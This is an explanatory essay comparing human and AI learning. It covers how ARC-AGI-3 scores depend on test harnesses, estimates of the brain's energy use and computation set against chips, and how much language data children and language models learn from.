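Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 8 actions and the median person in 12. A model that takes 16 actions scores 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one, so the rule change alone more than doubles its score.

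ARC Prize found that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The models of that spring completed very few levels, and an uncompleted level scored zero under either rule. The choice of baseline would matter much more for a model that completes most levels, but slowly.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
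| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Official | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

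OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, since the model had finished harder commercial games. Its researchers found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 grids would fit. One level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose its record of the start of a level before reaching the end.

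OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and *compaction* summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. With these settings, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

News coverage compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores came from different harnesses and different sets of games. ARC Prize's benchmark paper describes the public games as easier, while its later testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, which fits the paper, but it is only one model.

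In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two setups. The *Standard harness* gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The *Provider Adapter* lets a model use its developer's memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

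| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so small differences within a column may be due to chance. Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

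Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology news site, made the same comparison and later corrected it. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even in games they solved. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. If so, a low score for such a model mostly means that it never worked out the rules.

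### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every model the same interface. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Testers can see the notes in the Standard harness, but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

As with AlexNot, a score may also reflect the designers' knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but that the model scored 0% on another game with or without it.

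OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no strategy for the games. OpenAI argues that they match how its models are trained and how customers use them. Chollet accepts part of this argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

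News reports disagree about how open the Provider Adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Customers can switch these features on, so Astra's result doesn't depend on tools available only in a laboratory. However, a rival's model may not be able to use OpenAI's version of the features.

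The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players in the San Francisco test center could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every move puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, as long as readers remember that it partly tests how well a model takes notes.

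ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a much more extensive harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting where the patrols would go. The people in the study had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Using computation to save actions

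Because only actions count, a system can improve its score by computing more between them. Zeng and colleagues built their harness, Schema, around this idea. The language model writes a program that predicts what each move in the game will do. Schema checks the program against all the moves so far and shows the model any mistakes. The model can then search for a plan inside the program, where trial moves don't count as actions, before playing it in the real game. If the game behaves differently from the prediction, Schema stops the plan so the model can revise its program.

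Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games when run in Claude Code, a coding tool that already let it keep notes and run programs. In Schema it scored 99.2%, completing all 25 games with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The planning step accounts for part of the gain. On one level of ls20, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 65 actions with Schema's planning tools and 233 without them.

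By the rules of ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5 in Schema learns these games more efficiently than people, but counting computation as well might reverse the ranking. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to apply that understanding. They used only the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so the 99.2% score doesn't measure how well Schema would do on the private ones. Schema also improved results on two other benchmarks, so it is less likely to suit only ARC-AGI-3.

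A competition entry from autumn 2026 shows how far public and hidden results can differ. Banwait's system, Sarbloh, runs a freely downloadable language model on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection and a nine-hour limit. It averaged 59.4% in one pass through the public games but scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games. Levels are weighted differently in the two scores, and the time limit may have lowered the hidden one. The hidden score was still far above the 1.21% that an earlier prizewinner achieved under the same limits.

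Banwait blames many failures on the grids of numbers that models receive instead of colored pictures. He gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different forms. It took 200 to 300 actions on the number version without finishing, but finished in 12 to 24 when given a picture. With a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it finished in 6.

This was a single trial with one model, so the exact figures mean little. ARC Prize denies that the number format limits leading models, because Opus 4.6 solved a game in that format once it had the Duke harness. But a model can solve a game from numbers and still waste moves working out what a person sees at a glance.

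### Whether the games were unfamiliar

The action count measures learning only if the games are new to the player. ARC-AGI-3's test games are private, but its format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and developers can make similar games for training.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize credited the model's 30.2% to better logical reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used for training.

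The same question applies to Astra, which came out more than a year after the preview. Its result would still have value if it had practiced, because the semi-private games use many mechanics that the public ones don't. But practice would give it an advantage over a person who came to the test center without any.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this general intelligence

When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a "step-function change", but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

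ARC Prize gives several reasons. The games have a narrow format, and their rules are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game also has a definite goal that a player can reach. Work outside a game often has no clear finish, and the same action can turn out differently the next day. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 135 grid games cover very few of those skills.

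ARC Prize said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. In April, when models scored below 1%, it presented its human results as proof that AGI hadn't arrived. In September a model passed the test, and ARC Prize still said AGI hadn't arrived. Although this can look like a change of standard, the April and September statements are consistent if the games test an ability that is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

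Other tests from the time of Astra's launch support this caution. Astra had become far better at learning grid games, but its average across a broader set of tasks had not changed. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW. It did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks and worse on scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

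## Comparing brains and machines on energy, computation and money

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra usually needed fewer moves than people, but it cost far more to run. How much more depends on what one counts as the cost of a person.

### The cost of one game

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. ARC Prize notes that most of this money pays for a person's time and willingness to take part, so it also estimates the cost of the brain's energy alone. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which comes to 0.03 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 90 minutes. At $0.20 per kWh, that energy costs $0.006 per session, or $0.00067 per game.

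Astra's run in the Standard harness at maximum effort cost $26,098. Over the 55 semi-private games, that is about $475 each.

| Cost of a person | Per game | Astra's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $12.78 | 37 |
| Brain's energy, priced as electricity | $0.00067 | 700,000 |

Astra's score and cost also depend on its settings. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or $342 a game. The Standard run with no reasoning scored much lower and cost $49,791, or $905 a game.

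Those figures are per game attempted. Astra must have completed nearly every level to score 99.9%, while people completed only 42% of their attempts at the public games. If the semi-private games were about as hard for people as the public ones, ARC Prize paid them about $35 per completed game, including bonuses and pay for failed attempts. Astra was only about ten times as expensive per completed game.

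### Why the prices aren't comparable

The $475 is based on what OpenAI charges customers to use the model. A developer's prices have to help pay for chips, buildings, staff and research as well as electricity, and the developer may set them above or below its costs. A wage depends on what else the person could be doing. A lawyer's brain uses about as much energy as a student's, but an hour of the lawyer's time costs much more.

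The ratio of 700,000 therefore compares OpenAI's full price with the cost of the human's energy alone. If electricity made up a tenth of the price (a share chosen only for illustration), Astra's energy would cost about $47 a game and the ratio would fall to 70,000.

Brains also run on a more expensive fuel than electricity, mostly glucose from food. A $5 meal of 700 calories contains about 0.8 kWh, so its energy costs roughly 30 times as much as electricity at $0.20 per kWh. At the meal's price per kWh, the energy a brain uses in a game costs about two cents.

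An employer deciding whether to hire a person or use a model needs to compare the wage with the model's price. Comparing their physical efficiency requires knowing how much energy each uses, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra are only in dollars.

### What to count as the brain's energy

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, reviewed studies that tracked glucose use and blood flow in the brain. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), they found that a demanding task takes only about 5% more energy than rest. An ARC-AGI-3 game lasted about ten minutes on average, so its energy could be any of these:

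| What counts | Power | Energy in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The extra effort of concentrating | 1 watt | 0.17 watt-hours |
| The whole brain | 20 watts | 3.3 watt-hours |
| The whole body | 100 watts | 17 watt-hours |

The top row leaves out too much, because the brain can't use the extra watt without also using the rest of its energy. At least half of the brain's energy maintains a steady voltage across its cell membranes so that the cells are ready to fire. But the brain's total also includes energy for work unrelated to the game, such as regulating temperature and breathing. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault told Quanta Magazine that most of the brain's energy goes to managing the body.

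An even narrower estimate of the brain's energy use counts only computation. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy that brain cells use to compute from the energy they use to send signals. In the preprint of their study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they estimated that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.

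Computers have the same imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a chip uses about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers but about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, more than 60,000 times as much. A tester who counted only the arithmetic would miss nearly all the energy. A data center also needs power for networking and cooling.

A comparison should include similar overheads on both sides. If the brain's figure includes its blood supply and upkeep, the computer's should include memory, cooling and idle machines. Comparing a whole brain with only one chip's arithmetic makes the computer look better than it is, while comparing the extra watt a brain uses to think with a whole data center makes the computer look worse.

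### Estimating the brain's computation

Engineers often rate a computer by how many *floating-point operations* it can do per second (FLOP/s). Each operation is a piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Brains have no such rating, but in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

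- The *mechanistic method* estimates the work of simulating the signals between brain cells. These pass through junctions called synapses, and the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them. If each of 10^14 synapses passed one signal a second, and a computer could reproduce its effect with one operation, 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough. Allowing 100 operations per signal, to cover learning and other complications, raises this to 10^16.
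- The *functional method* starts with a program that does part of the brain's work. An image classifier that handles ten pictures a second needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate multiplies this by 100, because people are better at recognizing things, and assumes that the task takes up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16.
- The *limit method* uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a maximum.
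- The *communication method* works from how fast information moves around the brain. One version assumes that brains have the same ratio of computation to communication as supercomputers, which gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith finds mechanistic estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

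Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. For the highest of his estimates based on image classifiers, he multiplied the classifier's requirements by 1,000, a figure he says he more or less made up. He also doubts that it always makes sense to ask what share of the brain's work a classifier does, any more than to ask what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. Neuroscientists can't yet supply much better inputs. They have had a wiring map of a worm with only 302 brain cells since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

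### Whether brains and chips use the same unit

Carlsmith estimates how much computing should be enough to match the brain, which isn't the same as how much the brain does. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks could replace the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is".

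Chip operations and signals between brain cells can be badly matched as units of computation. A chip multiplies two 32-bit numbers in a single operation, but a person doing it in their head needs a great many signals. Recognizing a predator in long grass, which brains evolved to do, could easily take more chip operations than brain signals.

This uncertainty also affects any figure for operations per joule. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, does about 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts, or 3.3 × 10^11 operations per joule. The table compares it with a 20-watt brain.

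| FLOP/s credited to the brain | Operations per joule | Brain's lead over the V100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 1.5 times |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 150 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 15,000 times |

The brain could be barely more energy-efficient than the V100 or thousands of times more efficient, and all three rows fall within the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. Newer chips do more computation per joule than the V100, so they would probably be more efficient than the brain on the lowest estimate.

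A computer needs memory as well as operations per second. By a rough estimate of how much synapses store, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Even the smaller cluster would draw 900 kilowatts, or 45,000 times as much power as a brain.

### Landauer's limit

The limit method depends on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

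Minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. When a computer resets a bit to 0, it erases the record of whether the bit was 0 or 1. The bit now has one possible state instead of two, so its disorder has decreased. Total disorder can't decrease under the second law of thermodynamics, so the computer has to compensate by releasing heat into its surroundings.

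Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and a computer can reproduce each step with one operation, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

Carlsmith thinks that both assumptions are probably true, but Landauer's principle doesn't prove them, because a computation can avoid erasing information. For example, if a computer multiplies 6 by 7 and keeps the 6 along with the answer, it can recover the 7 by dividing. *Reversible* computers would do this for every step and could in principle use less energy than the limit seems to allow. Few people have tried to build them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing, estimates that the field received tens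 of millions of dollars over several decades, while conventional computing received trillions.

Ordinary digital computers use 10^5 to 10^6 times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for each bit they erase. Most of the experts Carlsmith quotes think brains are also far from this limit. A typical electrical pulse in the cortex uses more than 10^10 times the minimum for one bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, gives the example of the signal to kick a leg, which uses far more energy than is needed to specify how much the muscle should move. David Wolpert, who proved some of the no-free-lunch theorems, makes a similar point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A nerve cell needs very complicated machinery to pass on a single bit, so he expects estimates based on Landauer's principle to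 greatly overstate how much the brain computes.

Levy and Calvert calculate that a brain cell computes about 10^8 times less per joule than the physical ideal. One dissenting paper, *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), claims that the cortex operates at Landauer's limit. It proposes that the real computing happens in events much smaller than electrical pulses, including single protons tunneling inside proteins. If so, the brain performs far more steps than the other estimates assume, but the paper would still have to show that those steps contribute to thinking.

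### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell argues in the forum post *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already close to the limits for its kind of hardware. He was partly responding to Yudkowsky, who put the brain's energy use at about a million times the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks a realistic limit must include three energy requirements that Landauer's formula leaves out.

1. A switch that used only the bare minimum of energy would give the wrong result about half the time. Cannell says a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt per bit, roughly 50 times the minimum.
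2. Signals have to travel along the brain's fibers, and each nanometer of ordinary wire uses up energy. For the brain's total length of wiring, he estimates about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if some errors are acceptable.
3. Synapses multiply signals in analog form, with the size of a number represented by how many charged particles move. To be as precise as an 8-bit number, a synapse needs about 100,000 particles. For all synapses together, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

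These add up to 2 watts at most. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses around 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Brain cells fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. An artificial brain that used 10 watts at the brain's speed would need about 10 megawatts at a chip's speed. Independent evidence supports the idea that evolution gave up speed to save energy. According to Quanta Magazine, a brain cell would send the most information by firing about 250 times a second, but the most per unit of energy by firing fewer than 10 times, and brain cells average about 4.

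A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three additional energy requirements. A reliable bit needs more energy while the computer stores it, but a machine could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. The post puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 in Cannell's analysis. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Superconducting wires also avoid the energy loss, although they need extreme cooling.

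Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit. He considers reversible computers and superconducting wiring impractical for the foreseeable future. When a commenter said that this made "thermodynamic limits" a misleading name for his claim, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

The reply is right about thermodynamics. Cannell's limits are engineering limits, and a new kind of hardware could beat them without breaking any law of physics. His narrower claim is still useful for judging how much chips of the current kind can improve. His estimate also doesn't directly contradict Levy and Calvert's factor of 10^8, because they measure against the physical ideal, while he first adds the energy needed for reliable switches and ordinary wires.

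Neither limit shows how well a brain or computer uses its operations. A perfectly efficient chip could still run a program that tries every possible answer. Cannell says his argument about the brain's software is softer and less quantitative than the one about its hardware, and one critic objects that the software argument covers little beyond vision.

### Sharing out the cost of training

The figures for ARC-AGI-3 leave out the resources needed to produce the player. A person needs years of upbringing and schooling before a 90-minute session, and a model has to be trained, which requires running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played about 5 million games of Go during training.

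If training takes an amount of energy E and the finished model does N tasks that each use r, the average per task is r + E ÷ N. Suppose that training takes 50 million kWh and each task takes another 0.001 kWh. The last column compares the result with the 0.0033 kWh a brain uses in ten minutes. (The figures for the model are invented.)

| Tasks over the model's life | Energy per task, with training | Compared with the brain |
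|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 kWh | 15,000 times as much |
| 1 billion | 0.051 kWh | 15 times as much |
| 1 trillion | 0.00105 kWh | A third as much |

The rows differ only in how much people use the model. Developers can copy a trained model onto as many machines as they have without training it again. A popular model can therefore look efficient even if its training was extremely wasteful, but the same model would look very inefficient if its developer withdrew it after a month.

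People can't be copied, so each new worker has to be raised separately. Over 20 years, the brain alone uses about 3,500 kWh at 20 watts. Spread over 80,000 working hours, this adds 44 watt-hours to the 20 the brain uses in each hour of work, roughly tripling the total. Parents' and teachers' time would cost much more than the energy.

The energy a machine uses per copy of a network also depends on how many copies share the hardware. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a single graphics chip from 2021 had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. An operator would need about 1,000 chips to run one copy, and those chips could run 1,000 copies at once. At 300 watts per chip, one copy running alone would use 300 kilowatts, but each copy would use only 300 watts if there were enough work for all 1,000.

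How much past energy use a comparison should include depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to ask an existing model one more question can ignore the training energy, because it has already been used. A company deciding whether to train a new model has to include it, along with the energy used in failed attempts. For a claim that machines *learn* more efficiently than people, training energy matters most, and dividing it by a trillion later uses would hide how much energy the learning took.

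It's hard to say how much of the past to count when comparing brains and machines. Evolution took billions of years to produce the brain a child is born with, and developers train models on text that people spent their lives writing. Counting all of human history for both would leave very little difference between them.

### Measuring intelligence in joules

Brains and chips both use energy, so several researchers have proposed measuring intelligence per joule. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) reviews earlier proposals that measure how much information a system learns, or how much control it gains over its surroundings, per joule. He objects that a system could learn a lot of information that is of no use to it. His own account keeps two quantities separate.

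*Adaptive reach* is the average chance that a system succeeds across a chosen range of environments. It measures ability and takes no account of energy. *Acquisition efficiency* measures learning:

Acquisition efficiency = useful information gained ÷ energy dissipated while learning

Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control something relevant to its goal. Dividing the energy by Landauer's minimum removes the units and adjusts for temperature, which puts a warm brain and a chilled chip on the same scale.

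In Djordjevic's example, an agent sees two signals, each on or off. One shows which action is safe, and the other is irrelevant. Three agents train for eight rounds.

| What the agent stores | Useful bits | Energy (in Landauer minimums) | Acquisition efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal that matters | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Every combination of signals | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
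| The irrelevant signal | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that stores every combination of signals and the agent that stores only the signal that matters both get all their training rounds right. The agent that stores every combination does worse in new environments with more irrelevant signals, where it encounters combinations it hasn't stored.

Keeping the two quantities separate avoids confusing learning with ability, as a single ratio might. A model that no longer learns has an acquisition efficiency of zero, however capable it is, because it gains no new useful information. A newborn learns constantly but can't do much yet. Combining the two quantities into a single score would require deciding how much weight to give learning relative to ability, and Djordjevic leaves that decision to readers of the profile.

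Djordjevic's acquisition efficiency resembles Chollet's measure, with energy in place of priors and experience. A program that tries a billion rules on three examples does well by Chollet's formula, but it would do badly by Djordjevic's if the computation used a lot of energy.

Real systems are difficult to measure. The example's energy figures assume two or three bit erasures per round at Landauer's minimum. An actual chip would use at least 100,000 times as much energy, and the ranking could change with the hardware. Djordjevic says estimating useful information is still an open problem and researchers will need different methods in different domains. The two-signal agent's useful information is one known bit, but for a language model, someone would have to list what matters across everything people ask it to do. Measuring adaptive reach would similarly require someone to choose the environments.

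The value of a joule also depends on the circumstances, even though the physical unit is the same everywhere. An animal short of food in winter can't spare much energy, while a company with cheap electricity and too few chips might be willing to use ten times the energy to get an answer sooner.

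## Comparing human and machine learning on data

Machines learn from hundreds of thousands of times more text than children do. The gap in data shrinks if we also count what a child sees, and it can even reverse if the count starts before birth.

### Words and tokens

Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. He gives a range because researchers have to extrapolate from samples of what children hear. The low figure is for children who grow up with little speech around them. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists two other published ranges for the same age, 10 to 35 million and 15 to 55 million, both within Frank's.

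According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Learner | Words heard or read | V4-Pro's tokens for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 5.5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 550,000 |
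| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 82,500 |

Tokens aren't quite words, and models split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) puts one model's training text at 12.5 trillion tokens by its own method and more than 15 trillion by others. But even at two tokens per word, V4-Pro would have had 275,000 times as many words as the five-year-old in the second row.

A more serious problem is that the two learners learned different things. V4-Pro's text included computer code, mathematics and scientific papers, which five-year-olds don't study. The table compares only the learners' data, not the skills they gained from it. Frank adds that researchers usually give models hard reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help.

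### Why the gap depends on age

Children also learn faster as they get older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, treats each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child can say it. In simplified form:

Odds that a child says a given word = constant × age^κ

If every drop were the same size, κ (kappa) would be 1, and the odds would grow in proportion to the time spent listening. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and got values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. So when a child's age increases by 10%, such as from 20 months to 22, the odds of saying a given word roughly triple, whereas with equal drops they would rise by only 10%.

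He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was about 1. Each tenfold increase in text removed about half of the error that more text could remove, regardless of how much the models had already learned.

Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve, and that children use the words they know to work out new ones. His evidence is a statistical fit, so it can't show which of these matters. The data also come from parents' reports of the words their children said, so some of the speed-up may come from children getting better at talking.

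### Counting the senses

A child who hears "cup" can usually see one, pick it up and drop it. Counting this sensory input as data can close the gap between how much data humans and machines learn from, but the result depends on a figure with no agreed value.

Frank's model of word learning assumes 365 waking hours a month, or 79 million waking seconds by age five. V4-Pro's training text comes to about 10^15 bits if each token takes four bytes. The sensory rates in this table are rough assumptions.

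| Bits per second credited to the senses | Child's total by age five | V4-Pro's text compared with the child's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 × 10^10 bits | 13,000 times as much |
| 10 million | 8 × 10^14 bits | 1.3 times as much |
| 1 billion | 8 × 10^16 bits | One seventy-fifth as much |

The highest rate is closer to what the light-sensitive cells in the eyes pick up, and the middle rate is closer to what the eyes send to the brain. The lowest rate takes into account that most of what a child sees is the same as a moment before. For example, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits at the middle rate but learns almost nothing from them.

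Chollet's formula would count only new information that is relevant to the task, which is sensible but hard to apply. Watching a cup fall, for example, teaches a child a lot about cups but very little about grammar. Text is repetitive too, so a tester who discounts repetition in a child's experience should also discount it in a model's training text. Children born blind learn to talk, so sight can't explain most of why children need fewer words than models, although blind children still touch things and take part in conversations.

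Neuroscience News' *AI Learns Language Like a Child* describes a New York University model that was given a child's view of the world and learned to connect words with visible objects. This shows that a model can learn some words by simple association, but naming such objects is only a small part of language.

Another explanation is that children get better data, since adults simplify their speech when talking to them. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, found that this kind of speech isn't especially valuable for training models. They think children have an advantage because they learn more efficiently. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about grammar. But transcripts leave out pointing and shared attention, so these results don't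 rule out that the whole situation in which children hear speech helps them learn.

### Whether to count evolution and pretraining

Newborns don't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. A comparison can treat this in three ways.

- Ignore evolution and start counting at birth.
- Count the genome as a prior. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the total is about 750 megabytes.
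- Count the search that produced the genome. Yudkowsky's estimate for evolution was about 10^44 experiments.

The genome is very small compared with V4-Pro's training text, which takes up about 130 terabytes. But the genome's size is a poor measure of how much it helps. A short set of instructions could greatly reduce how much a child has to learn if it builds a brain that is quick to notice objects and people.

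For machines, the same question is whether pretraining counts as the model's own experience. Pretraining resembles childhood because the model learns from experience, but it also resembles evolution because developers do it once and every copy of the model starts with the result. If pretraining is treated as evolution, the model's own experience begins when a user gives it a task.

| Treatment of evolution | Pretraining as childhood | Pretraining as evolution |
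|---|---|---|
| Ignored | People look more efficient: 60 million words against 33 trillion tokens | The model does: a few examples against years of childhood |
| Counted as the genome | People do: about 1 gigabyte against 130 terabytes | People do: about 1 gigabyte against 1.6 terabytes |
| Counted as the search | The model does: 10^44 experiments against 33 trillion tokens | The model does, by the same amount |

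The middle row adds the text of 60 million words, about 0.3 gigabytes, to the genome. When pretraining stands for evolution, the model's inheritance is its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, which the table counts as one byte each. If pretraining is like evolution, ignoring evolution in the first row means ignoring pretraining too. The bottom row counts everything, so it doesn't matter there what pretraining resembles. An experiment in evolution is a whole life and a token is a piece of a word, so that row shows only the direction of the difference. Even the direction could change if the tester also counted the evolution of the people who wrote the model's text.

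Pretraining doesn't closely resemble either a child's learning or evolution. A child starts with a brain that already works, while a model starts pretraining with random parameters. But unlike a newborn, a pretrained model knows facts such as the capital of France, and the genome is too small to hold an encyclopedia. A tester can avoid choosing between the comparisons by giving people and machines the same amount of text or the same new task.

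### The same amount of text

BabyLM is a yearly challenge, started in 2023, to train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants in the Strict track can use up to 100 million words, and those in Strict-Small up to 10 million. The rules don't limit computation. Entrants can train a model on the same text more than once, but the total including repeats can't exceed ten times the word limit. The organizers added this cap in 2025 because extra passes had been raising scores, and children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

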